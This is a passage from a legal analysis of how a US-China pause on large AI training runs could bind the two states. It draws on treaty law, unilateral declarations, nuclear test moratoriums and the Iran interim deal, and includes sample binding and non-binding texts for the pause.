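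The Commission has not yet drafted a list of indicators of intention, the part that courts would find most useful. Forteau is due to propose one in 2027. The Commission's members also have to settle what indirect legal effects a non-binding agreement can have. For instance, such an agreement might help to interpret an existing treaty. Members were more hesitant about whether a state that takes a position in a non-binding agreement could lose the right to change it.

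### The temporary freeze with Iran

The closest precedent for a temporary halt based on a political commitment is the Joint Plan of Action, which Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It froze the most worrying parts of Iran's nuclear programme while the governments negotiated a lasting settlement.

Both sides promised "voluntary measures" for six months. Iran would not enrich uranium above 5%, would dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and would make no further advances at its enrichment plants or its unfinished reactor at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would have daily access to the enrichment plants. In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions, promised not to impose new nuclear-related ones, and let Iran recover $4.2 billion of its oil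 revenue in instalments. The United States made its promise on new sanctions only for the administration and acknowledged the separate role of Congress. The text used the verb "undertake", as the South China Sea declaration did, but the word "voluntary" came soon after it.

The six months began on 20 January 2014, but the governments extended the arrangement that July and again in November. In the summer of 2015 they extended it by a few days at a time until they concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July. The interim limits stayed in place until the new deal took effect in January 2016, so the six-month freeze lasted almost two years.

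Iran largely kept to the deal. By July 2014 the inspectors had confirmed that Iran had diluted or converted all its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%. In November they reported that Iran had begun feeding gas into a new type of centrifuge at a test site. The United States considered this contrary to the deal, and Iran stopped. Neither side needed a court, because Iran received its money in stages, the other governments could restore the sanctions quickly, and the inspectors reported every month on Iran's compliance.

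The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was also a political commitment. The State Department told a member of Congress that year that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was respecting the nuclear limits. Lawyers disagreed about whether a Security Council resolution endorsing the deal had made any of it binding. When Iran sued the United States over the renewed sanctions, it relied on a 1955 friendship treaty. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to lift some restrictions in October 2018, and the US government announced the same day that it would terminate the friendship treaty. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year after the US exit, then began exceeding them in stages.

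The interim deal is good evidence that states can keep a short freeze without legal force when each can check on the other and both gain something during it. Whether legal force would have saved the 2015 deal is less clear. A treaty might have made leaving slower and harder, but the fate of the 1955 treaty suggests that it would not have stopped a determined president.

An AI pause would also lack the existing inspection system that the interim Iran deal built on. Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency already legally obliged it to accept nuclear inspections, and the deal added voluntary measures. No international inspectorate counts training operations in American or Chinese data centres. However, like the interim deal, a 180-day pause would usually operate under a single US president.

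### What the two governments have said about AI

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese government each included this point in their own summary of the meeting. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay, calls the result a non-binding "joint statement" but cites only the White House's summary. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, describes it as a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement, with neither country's restraint depending on the other's. That description seems right, because affirming a need only states a shared opinion, and the presidents attached no procedure or further step to it.

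After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US and Chinese governments described what they had agreed on AI differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. A protocol can be a type of treaty, but the word can also mean a working procedure. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". According to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, the White House presented the wider summit as a businesslike reset of trade, while Beijing presented it as the first move towards a multiyear framework of "strategic stability".

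The Washington summit in September produced more specific promises. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also said the countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same dialogue and channel. It still called the technology AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead.

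The two accounts match closely enough to suggest a common understanding, but they contain little evidence that either country intended to be legally bound. A promise to exchange views does not restrict what either country may build. Neither account covers who would run the incident channel, when it would open or what would count as an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page statement also announced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The two sides announced no such document for the AI channel, so they probably regarded it as the less formal of the two.

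A pause would have been surprising in any case. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi asked for AI development to stay under human control, which is compatible with training larger models.

After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. One says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, while the other says no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which would leave out many smaller decisions. Voice of America reported that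 no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's account expressed the broader idea that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

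Spoken agreements can bind states under customary law, and presidents need no full powers, so the lack of a shared text does not settle the legal question. But a government that claimed such an agreement would have to prove what both presidents said and that both meant to create a legal obligation. For Shenzhen, the only public evidence of a specific rule is one American official's interview. None of the four understandings looks like a binding agreement, and none limits training. A different test applies to whether one president's public promise could bind his own country alone.

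### Parallel restraint or a negotiated deal

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" instead of bargaining between the two governments. Each country would reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange testing methods and warnings about new threats. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus. He also doubts that a government would do safety work well if it saw the work as a concession to a rival. MacCarthy and Schonander agree. They would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust, and they suggest the Lima declaration as a template for any understandings that emerge.

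Parallel measures make sense where each country would want to act anyway. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons protects a country even if its rival does not do the same. But a country that halts training alone may fall behind. If each government will pause only when the other does, they have to negotiate the threshold, the length and how to check compliance. Sheehan's point about reluctant concessions also applies less to a halt, because making a model safe takes skill and sustained effort, while a company can leave its chips idle without believing in the reason.

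Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The China Focus essay adds a practical reason to negotiate early. It estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries work at the frontier, whereas American trade controls had to cover 50,000 exporters. Governments could therefore apply a rule on, say, independent audits of large training runs more easily now than in five years. The essay claims that a rule negotiated now "will bind", but its argument is about whether companies could evade the rule, not whether the rule would be law.

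Sheehan accepts that parallel measures may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. They already look insufficient for a pause, unless each government decides that stopping is worthwhile even if the other carries on. But a negotiated deal need not be a treaty. Under the interim deal with Iran, each side acted because the other did, although the deal had no legal force.

### The example pause, written both ways

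The example pause is ambiguous as written. Lawyers often read "will" as political and "shall" as legal, and the plan to negotiate a treaty could mean that the governments were leaving legal obligations for later, as in the Bata text. But the two pages set an exact limit and a fixed period, and they take effect at once. These features make the pause more like the Doha minutes, which listed commitments the parties had accepted. Without other evidence of intention, a court would probably find the text binding. Two governments acting in good faith could disagree about this and accuse each other of cheating.

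They could avoid the problem with a few changes. A binding version might read:

> The Government of the United States of America and the Government of the People's Republic of China have agreed as follows. For 180 days after this Agreement enters into force, neither Party shall permit any person in its territory to begin a training run of more than 10^27 operations. If the Parties cannot settle a dispute about this Agreement within 14 days, either may refer it to three arbitrators, whose decision shall be final. This Agreement creates obligations under international law and enters into force on signature.

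The sentence about legal obligations is the main evidence that the agreement is binding. The arbitration clause supports that reading and also gives the Parties a way to settle disputes, which they need because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. They would still need to provide for the appointment of arbitrators, and for it to happen quickly if they wanted a decision before the pause ended.

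A political version might read:

> The United States and China have reached the following political understanding. For 180 days from today, each participant intends not to allow new training runs of more than 10^27 operations in its territory, as long as the other does the same. Officials will meet every 30 days to exchange information about compliance. Either participant may withdraw by informing the other. This understanding is not legally binding under international law.

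This version leaves out arbitration so that nothing contradicts the disclaimer. It replaces "Party" and "shall" with "participant" and "intends", though these changes would matter little without the last sentence. The US government might still have to report the text to Congress, since US law also requires it to report some non-binding documents.

The governments could start with a political agreement and replace it with a binding one later. Britain and Rwanda did this in less than three weeks. They had arranged in a 2022 memorandum to send asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda, and the British Supreme Court ruled on 15 November 2023 that these removals were unlawful. By 5 December the two countries had concluded what an arbitrator, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*, calls a "binding instrument". Britain later argued that the two governments had agreed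 in November 2024 to release it from future payments, and the tribunal found in May 2026 that Rwanda had agreed to forgo them, according to JURIST's *International court unanimously rules in favor of UK in Rwanda asylum dispute* (2026). Governments in a binding pause would also need to word their letters carefully, because a loosely worded one about an exemption for one company could change what they owed each other.

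Suppose that on day 60 China discovers an American training run above the limit. Under the binding version, China could demand that the United States stop the run, take the dispute to the arbitrators and, if the breach were serious enough, suspend its own obligation to halt training. Under the political version, it could let its companies resume training immediately, and the United States would have no legal grounds to object.

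## When one state's announced pause binds it

A president could also announce at a press conference, without a shared text, that the country is halting large training runs. Such a public statement, called a unilateral declaration, can bind the state that makes it even if no other state has agreed to anything. The rule comes mainly from a 1970s dispute over nuclear testing.

### France's last atmospheric tests

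Between 1966 and 1972 France held six series of atmospheric nuclear tests in French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa atoll. Australia and New Zealand objected to the fallout and sued France in May 1973. France refused to appear in court and held two more series, in 1973 and 1974, despite the court's interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory.

In 1974, while the case was pending, French officials began to talk about stopping. In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) examined their statements in order:

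- On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events, be the last of this type".
- On 25 July the president told a press conference he had already made it clear that this round would be the last.
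- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to begin testing underground the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister told reporters twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

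None of these officials said France was accepting a legal obligation, and France had always maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law. Australia did not think it had received a promise. Its attorney-general told the Senate that the French foreign minister's words fell far short of an undertaking.

The Court nevertheless found that France had bound itself, and it held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. It reasoned that a state must do what it publicly declares it will do if it intends to be bound. The declaration can be spoken or written, and it binds the state even if the state receives nothing in return and no other state accepts it or replies. The Court based the rule on good faith, which is also why treaties bind. Other states may trust such a declaration and insist that the state respect it.

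The International Court of Justice treated the statements of the president, and of the ministers acting under his authority, as a single whole, so the vaguer ones did not have to bind France on their own. The later statements removed any qualification implied by "in the normal course of events". Because France had addressed the whole world, it owed the obligation to the international community and not only to the two countries suing it. The Court also held that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to change its mind. Its companion judgment of the same day, *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)*, ended New Zealand's case on the same ground.

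This reasoning is weakest on France's intention. The Court said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. Yet it found that France had intended to bind itself legally through press conferences and a television interview, even though the French government denied having any legal duty to stop testing. The finding also let the Court avoid deciding whether atmospheric testing was lawful, which may have made it more attractive.

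France never tested in the atmosphere again. The Court had said that Australia and New Zealand could each ask it to examine the situation if the basis of the judgment was affected. New Zealand tried this in 1995, when France resumed underground testing at Mururoa. The Independent reported that the Court refused by 12 votes to three to proceed, and that New Zealand's prime minister called the ruling "purely technical". But the ruling reflected the limits of France's promise, which covered only atmospheric tests. France had openly said it would continue underground. Similarly, a government that announced a halt to training runs above a certain size would remain free to allow many runs just below it.

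### A foreign minister's spoken promise

The older precedent is a 1919 conversation between Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, and the Danish envoy. Denmark wanted other countries to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland, while Norway wanted Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. On 14 July the envoy told Ihlen that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes on Spitsbergen and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and he made a note of this reply. Norway later refused to confirm it in writing, and in 1931 proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland.

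In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Denmark by 12 votes to two in *Eastern Greenland* (available on the case-law database WorldCourts). The court held it "beyond all dispute" that Norway was bound by Ihlen's reply, which he gave as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, to another country's diplomat about a matter within his field.

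Norway objected that Denmark had not mentioned its plan to extend its trade monopoly to the whole island. The judges thought Norway could have foreseen this, since the United States had understood a similar Danish request that way. They also refused to read the words "in the settlement of this question" as a condition that would cancel the promise if no settlement followed. A court might likewise not read a president's promise to halt training "to give negotiators time" as ending if the talks fail, so it would be safer for the president to state that condition explicitly.

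The case is stronger authority for spoken promises than for one-sided ones. The judges noted that the Danish and Norwegian positions appeared to depend on each other, which would have made the exchange a two-sided engagement. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti, who dissented, thought the court should first have asked whether the two governments had made a valid agreement.

### The 2006 Guiding Principles

The International Law Commission worked on unilateral acts for almost a decade. According to its summary of that work, its special rapporteur, Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño, wrote nine reports, and the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2006 that took note of the resulting principles and commended their dissemination. The principles are not a treaty, so their authority depends largely on the court rulings behind them.

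In its draft report, the International Law Commission (2006) explained that lawyers from different traditions disagreed partly because they defined "unilateral act" differently. Some required an express will to be bound, while others included any conduct that had legal effects. The Commission limited its principles to formal declarations that a state makes intending to create obligations, but acknowledged that other behaviour, sometimes even silence, can also bind a state.

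The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) start from the *Nuclear Tests* rule and follow the *Armed Activities* ruling on who may speak for a state. That ruling accepted that technical ministers, as well as presidents and foreign ministers, may bind a state by their statements. Domestic limits on an official's authority seem to matter little in practice. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later set aside under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to make it, but Colombia did not challenge the commitment internationally.

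A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails. Readers should start with the text, then consider the context and circumstances, and be particularly cautious if the declaration has no specific addressee. Other governments' reactions are also evidence of whether a declaration is binding. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers made statements about the security of countries without nuclear weapons. Many of those countries doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts.

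A state can't impose obligations on other states by declaring them. A US announcement that "the United States and China will pause" would not bind China unless China clearly accepted it.

The last principle forbids a state to revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. It lists three factors for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary, and the Commission left the list open:

- any terms in the declaration about revocation
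- how far the states to which the obligation is owed have relied on it
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed

For an AI pause, reliance would probably matter most. If China had left data centres idle because of an American announcement, the United States would find it harder to withdraw without warning. It would also struggle to justify withdrawal by a change of circumstances, because the Commission ties that excuse to the strict limits that apply to treaties. Under those limits, the change must be one the parties did not foresee. A rival company's progress during the pause would hardly qualify, since everyone would expect it.

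### Statements made while governments negotiate

Governments would probably announce an AI pause during talks, when they could sign an agreement instead. Two later cases make the French precedent harder to apply in that situation.

In December 1974 Mali and Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, fought over their border, and a mediation commission of the Organisation of African Unity took up the dispute. In April 1975 Mali's head of state told the France-Presse news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this remark had bound Mali to accept the commission's solution, but Mali called it "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

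In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)* that the remark did not bind Mali. The judges contrasted Mali's position with France's. France could commit itself only by unilateral declaration, because it could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that its tests were lawful. Mali and Upper Volta could have made an ordinary reciprocal agreement to accept the commission's findings, but had not.

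In the second case, *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), landlocked Bolivia claimed before the International Court of Justice that Chile had a legal duty to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. Bolivia relied on a century of Chilean statements, including that Chile was willing to help Bolivia obtain its own coast and to listen to Bolivian proposals. The court found that these statements expressed willingness to negotiate, not an obligation to do so. Chile had offered Bolivia a strip of coast in exchange for territory in the 1970s, but that did not change the result.

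Bolivia also argued estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a clear position after another state has relied on it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because Chile's statements did not indicate an obligation, and because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its own position to its detriment or to Chile's advantage. The Court also rejected Bolivia's claim of a "legitimate expectation". It noted that arbitrators use this idea in disputes between investors and states under particular treaty clauses, but found no general principle of that kind between states.

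These rulings leave open the possibility that a pause announced during negotiations can bind a state. Mali's leader made an exaggerated remark about a future decision by a body that had no power to decide, and he did not make it during talks with Upper Volta. An announcement that a country has stopped specified training runs, from today until a fixed date, is much clearer than that remark or Chile's willingness to listen. The Bolivian case would apply more directly to a president who said only that the country was "ready to discuss pacing".

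But the Mali ruling puts a heavy burden on anyone who claims that such an announcement is binding. If Washington and Beijing are already negotiating, a court will ask why they did not sign an agreement. A US president might answer that the Senate would have rejected a treaty. That would explain why he made an announcement instead, but it would also suggest that he wanted to avoid a legal obligation.

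Private offers have even less effect. In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice repeated an older rule that it cannot consider proposals made in direct negotiations if those negotiations do not produce a complete agreement. If an American negotiator offers a 180-day halt and the talks collapse, China cannot later enforce the offer. The French statements counted because France made them publicly and outside any negotiation.

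### Test moratoriums since 1958

Nuclear powers have often announced halts to testing, usually with conditions. The Soviet Union announced one on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. They did, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the opening of test-ban talks in Geneva on 31 October. He would extend the suspension year by year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, if the governments were setting up an inspection system and if disarmament talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this freed the United States from its offer but that it would hold back for the time being, and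 all three countries then stopped testing.

The promises soon diverged. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower announced that the United States would be free to test from 1 January 1960 but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and Western threats over Berlin, and it exploded a device on 1 September. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later.

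The halt had lasted almost three years, but its end would have been hard to call a clear breach of law. The American promise had expired, except for the commitment to give notice before resuming tests. The Soviet promise depended on what "the Western powers" did, and the two sides could argue about whether France's first test counted as a Western resumption. The halt also did not forbid preparations, so the Soviet Union could plan a large series of tests while still officially refraining from testing.

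A new set of nuclear test moratoriums began with the Soviet Union's in October 1991. The United States stopped testing in September 1992. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the American halt on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October, but Clinton kept the halt anyway. When a condition fails, a government may resume but does not have to. France suspended its tests in 1992, resumed them in 1995 and stopped for good in January 1996. China announced a moratorium in July 1996, shortly before governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force.

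These halts were under strain by early 2026, although none of the five countries had openly resumed nuclear explosions. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told officials to draw up proposals on possible Russian tests. In February 2026 a US official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Such an accusation matters to a conditional moratorium because each government decides for itself whether the other has broken the condition, often from intelligence it will not publish.

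### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for a year after it expired, as long as the United States did the same and did not upset the balance between the two forces. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States made no matching formal commitment.

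Just before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said it had received no formal answer and considered both sides free of their obligations. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of prolonging the old limits. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would still observe the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union had likewise announced separately that they would respect an expiring arms agreement.

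The Russian statements show how much depends on the exact condition. Putin's September statement could be read as an offer that needed a matching American commitment, in which case it lapsed when none came. Lavrov's condition depended only on American conduct, so the United States could satisfy it without promising anything. His statement was also specific, and a foreign minister can bind his state. But a week earlier his ministry had declared Russia free of its obligations, which is strong evidence that it saw the new restraint as a policy rather than a legal duty.

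A promise can be legally binding, not just political, even if it includes a phrase such as "as long as others do the same". The phrase can limit the obligation, so that it ends or is suspended when the other side stops complying. The state would not need to justify a revocation then, because it would have promised nothing beyond that point. But the phrase leaves room for dispute over who the "others" are, what counts as "the same" and who decides. A declaration that is conditional on a promise in return can also be an offer. If the other government accepts, the two may have made an agreement.

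### Two presidents announce a halt

Suppose nobody signs the example pause. Instead, the US president tells a press conference:

> For 180 days from today, the United States will not allow any new training run of more than 10^27 operations in its territory.

The next day China's president makes the same announcement about China. Both presidents can bind their countries, and both statements are public and specify the pause's exact length and threshold. China could argue that the statements are at least as clear as anything French officials said in 1974.

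The United States would reply that the two governments were already negotiating and could have signed these terms if they had wanted a legal obligation. Without further evidence that the United States intended to be bound, this reply would probably succeed. It would be weaker if the secretary of state repeated the promise at the United Nations as a commitment that other countries could rely on. China might also argue that the two announcements together amounted to an unsigned agreement, especially if officials had exchanged drafts and agreed on the wording beforehand.

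Even if the American announcement were binding, it would be read narrowly wherever its scope was in doubt. The promise covers only "new" runs on US territory, so it would probably exclude a run that began the day before and a run by an American company in a data centre abroad. Negotiators could settle both points in a signed agreement after an hour of negotiation.

The French declarations bound France towards the world at large. If the announcement bound the United States in the same way, Japan or Brazil could also demand that the United States keep its word, which they could not do under a two-country agreement. China could not release the United States from the promise on behalf of other states.

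Suppose that on day 60 the US president declares the halt over because a Chinese laboratory has released a stronger model. If the lab trained the model before the pause, China has kept its word. If the original statement was binding, revoking it would probably be arbitrary, since it contained no right to withdraw and China had kept its chips idle in reliance on it. But if the president had added "as long as China does the same" and China had allowed a new run above the limit, the American obligation would have ended by its own terms.

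A president who wanted the halt to be legally binding could add that the United States "accepts this as an obligation under international law". One who wanted to avoid that could call it "a policy that we may change at any time". Either sentence would do more to settle whether the halt is binding than the rest of the announcement. A president could also follow Eisenhower's example and promise notice before any resumption, say 14 days, so that the other government would not learn of it from a finished training run.

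## Between signature and ratification

Two governments could sign a pause treaty instead of only making matching announcements, but months or years might pass before both ratified it. A company can train a frontier model in four to six months, so any obligations that bind the two countries before ratification could matter as much as the treaty itself.

### When a signature is enough

Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can consent to a treaty by signing it, exchanging documents, ratifying, accepting or approving it, acceding to it (joining later without having signed), or using any other method they agree on. Acceptance and approval work much like ratification.

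Under Article 12, whether a signature alone binds a state depends on what the states intended. Article 14 applies nearly the same tests to ratification, but adds that a representative can sign "subject to ratification". That signature does not bind the state until it ratifies, even if the treaty never mentions ratification. If only the American representative signed this way, China could not assume that the pause had begun.

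The Convention has no default rule for a text that doesn't say whether signature is enough to bind a state or ratification is also required. At the conference that adopted the Convention, some delegations wanted signature to be enough in such cases, and others wanted to require ratification. Neither proposal won enough support.

Negotiators can also give a weaker signature, *ad referendum*, meaning subject to confirmation. Until the state confirms it, this signature normally only fixes the wording, as initials do. Once confirmed, it becomes a full signature, normally dating from the day the official signed. A Treasury Secretary without full powers could sign the example pause this way on Monday and leave the president to confirm it on Friday. If the text also required ratification, the state would still have to ratify it.

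The example pause takes effect at once, so if its two pages are legally binding, they need no ratification. The governments also promise to negotiate a follow-up treaty, but until it is written, neither can defeat its object and purpose or apply it provisionally. Suppose the negotiators finish this treaty on day 100. It keeps the limit of 10^27 operations for two years, and both governments sign it subject to ratification.

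### The duty not to defeat a signed treaty

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified owes the same duty until the treaty enters into force, as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The United States is not a party to the Convention but has accepted such a duty for treaties it signed, including SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union that it never ratified.

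Under Article 18, governments that have signed a pause treaty may still do things that it will later forbid, provided the treaty can achieve its purpose afterwards. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft would have imposed a broader duty, which began as soon as states agreed to negotiate and covered acts "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object. The conference removed the negotiating stage and narrowed the rule to acts that "would defeat" the treaty. Two governments that are still negotiating a pause therefore owe each other nothing under Article 18.

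Judges have seldom applied the rule, and mostly in easy cases. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal ruled against Turkey for seizing a Greek claimant's property after the two countries had signed the Treaty of Lausanne but before it entered into force. In December 1993 the European Community imposed a customs duty on Austrian gearboxes less than two weeks before a free-trade agreement that prohibited such duties took effect. A European court annulled the measure in 1997, relying on the principle of good faith that underlies Article 18.

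A state can end the duty with a letter. In May 2002 the US government told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and so had no further legal obligations from its signature of December 2000. A later president who disliked the follow-up pause treaty could do the same in a day.

### Thirty years of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the best-known example of a treaty stuck at this stage. The United States, Russia and China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but it can enter into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

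The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty on 13 October 1999, and approval required a two-thirds majority in favor. Some Republican senators thought the vote had ended any American obligation. The Clinton administration disagreed, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told other governments that the United States would continue to respect its obligations as a signatory. The administration had the better argument, because the president speaks for the country abroad and had not given up on ratification.

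In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification, but it sent no letter like the one on the Rome Statute. Article 18 does not prescribe how a state must make clear its intention not to become a party, so that announcement might have been enough. But a government with no plans to ratify has not necessarily ruled out ratification by its successors.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it remained a signatory and was only putting itself on the same footing as the United States. Oddly, the withdrawal deprived Russia of an argument that its interim duty had lapsed. A state that has ratified can argue this if entry into force is unduly delayed, but the exception for delay does not apply to states that have only signed.

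Lawyers also disagree about what the duty forbids. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the UN Security Council took note of this. The opposing view is that the treaty could still work after one small test, once the missing states ratified it, so only a longer series would defeat its object and purpose. The five countries also have separate moratoriums on testing, so it is hard to tell how much Article 18 has contributed to their restraint.

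### Would a larger training run breach Article 18?

Suppose an American company starts a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations the week after the two governments sign the follow-up treaty. With 300,000 of the chips assumed for the example pause, the run takes about 116 days and finishes before either country has ratified.

China could argue that the run breaches Article 18 because it cannot be undone. The company can copy the finished model to another data centre within hours, and China could never verify that every copy had been deleted. If the treaty is meant to keep both countries from having a model of that size for two years, the run defeats that purpose before the treaty takes effect. The run also gives the United States a lead that the treaty would help to preserve, so China would have less reason to ratify.

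The United States would answer that the treaty limits training runs, not models, and that it can still stop every run planned for the next two years. Article 18 does not oblige anyone to observe the limit early. It also concerns what states do, and a private company trained this model. The government only failed to stop the training, perhaps because it had no statutory power to do so.

The American answer is probably right for a single private run. It would be much weaker if the government had paid for the run, supplied the chips or urged companies to finish before ratification. The treaty's length also matters, because a few large runs could leave a 180-day limit with almost nothing to prevent but would not defeat a two-year one.

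Negotiators could remove doubt by stating in the treaty that any training run above the limit between signature and entry into force would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Five nuclear powers made a similar statement about nuclear test explosions in 2016, 20 years after signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### Applying the treaty before ratification

Provisional application goes much further than Article 18, because it makes all or part of a treaty binding before the treaty enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows it if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The article leaves many details open, some of which the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) fills in. The guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law.

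States can agree on provisional application in the treaty, in a separate exchange of letters or by a conference resolution. One state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but according to the guide the others must expressly accept, and silence is not enough. Practice has not always been so strict. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not provide for provisional application. The head of the organisation that oversees the convention replied that Syria's "request" would go to the member states, and none of them objected.

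Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application creates a legal obligation to perform the treaty in good faith, and a state that breaches it is responsible under international law. But ending provisional application is easier than leaving a treaty in force, because a state can do so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. It can also do so on other grounds, such as a serious breach by another state.

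The International Law Commission decided not to require a notice period for ending provisional application, partly to keep it flexible. Unless the pause agreement sets one, a state's withdrawal can take effect as soon as the other side receives notice. China could then withdraw and let a company start a large training run the same day. Rights and obligations that had already arisen would normally survive, so the United States could still complain about an earlier breach.

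The International Law Commission collected sample clauses that show how governments have adapted provisional application. Under one arms control clause, the parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe applied parts of a new document provisionally from 31 May to 15 December 1996, while they waited for every party to approve it. That was 198 days, close to the length of the example pause.

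A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty, whether the treaty is in force or provisionally applied. But states may agree to limit provisional application to what their domestic law allows. For example, a 2009 agreement on rapid-response forces, which Russia and its allies signed in Moscow, applies from signature "unless it contravenes the national laws of the Parties". The Commission accepts such limits if they are clear enough. It also warns that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures.

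### How courts read the Yukos clause

A domestic-law limit of this kind led to a dispute over more than $50 billion. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in December 1994 but never ratified it. Under Article 45, signatories agreed to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this was "not inconsistent" with their constitutions, laws or regulations. A signatory could opt out by declaration when it signed, but Russia did not.

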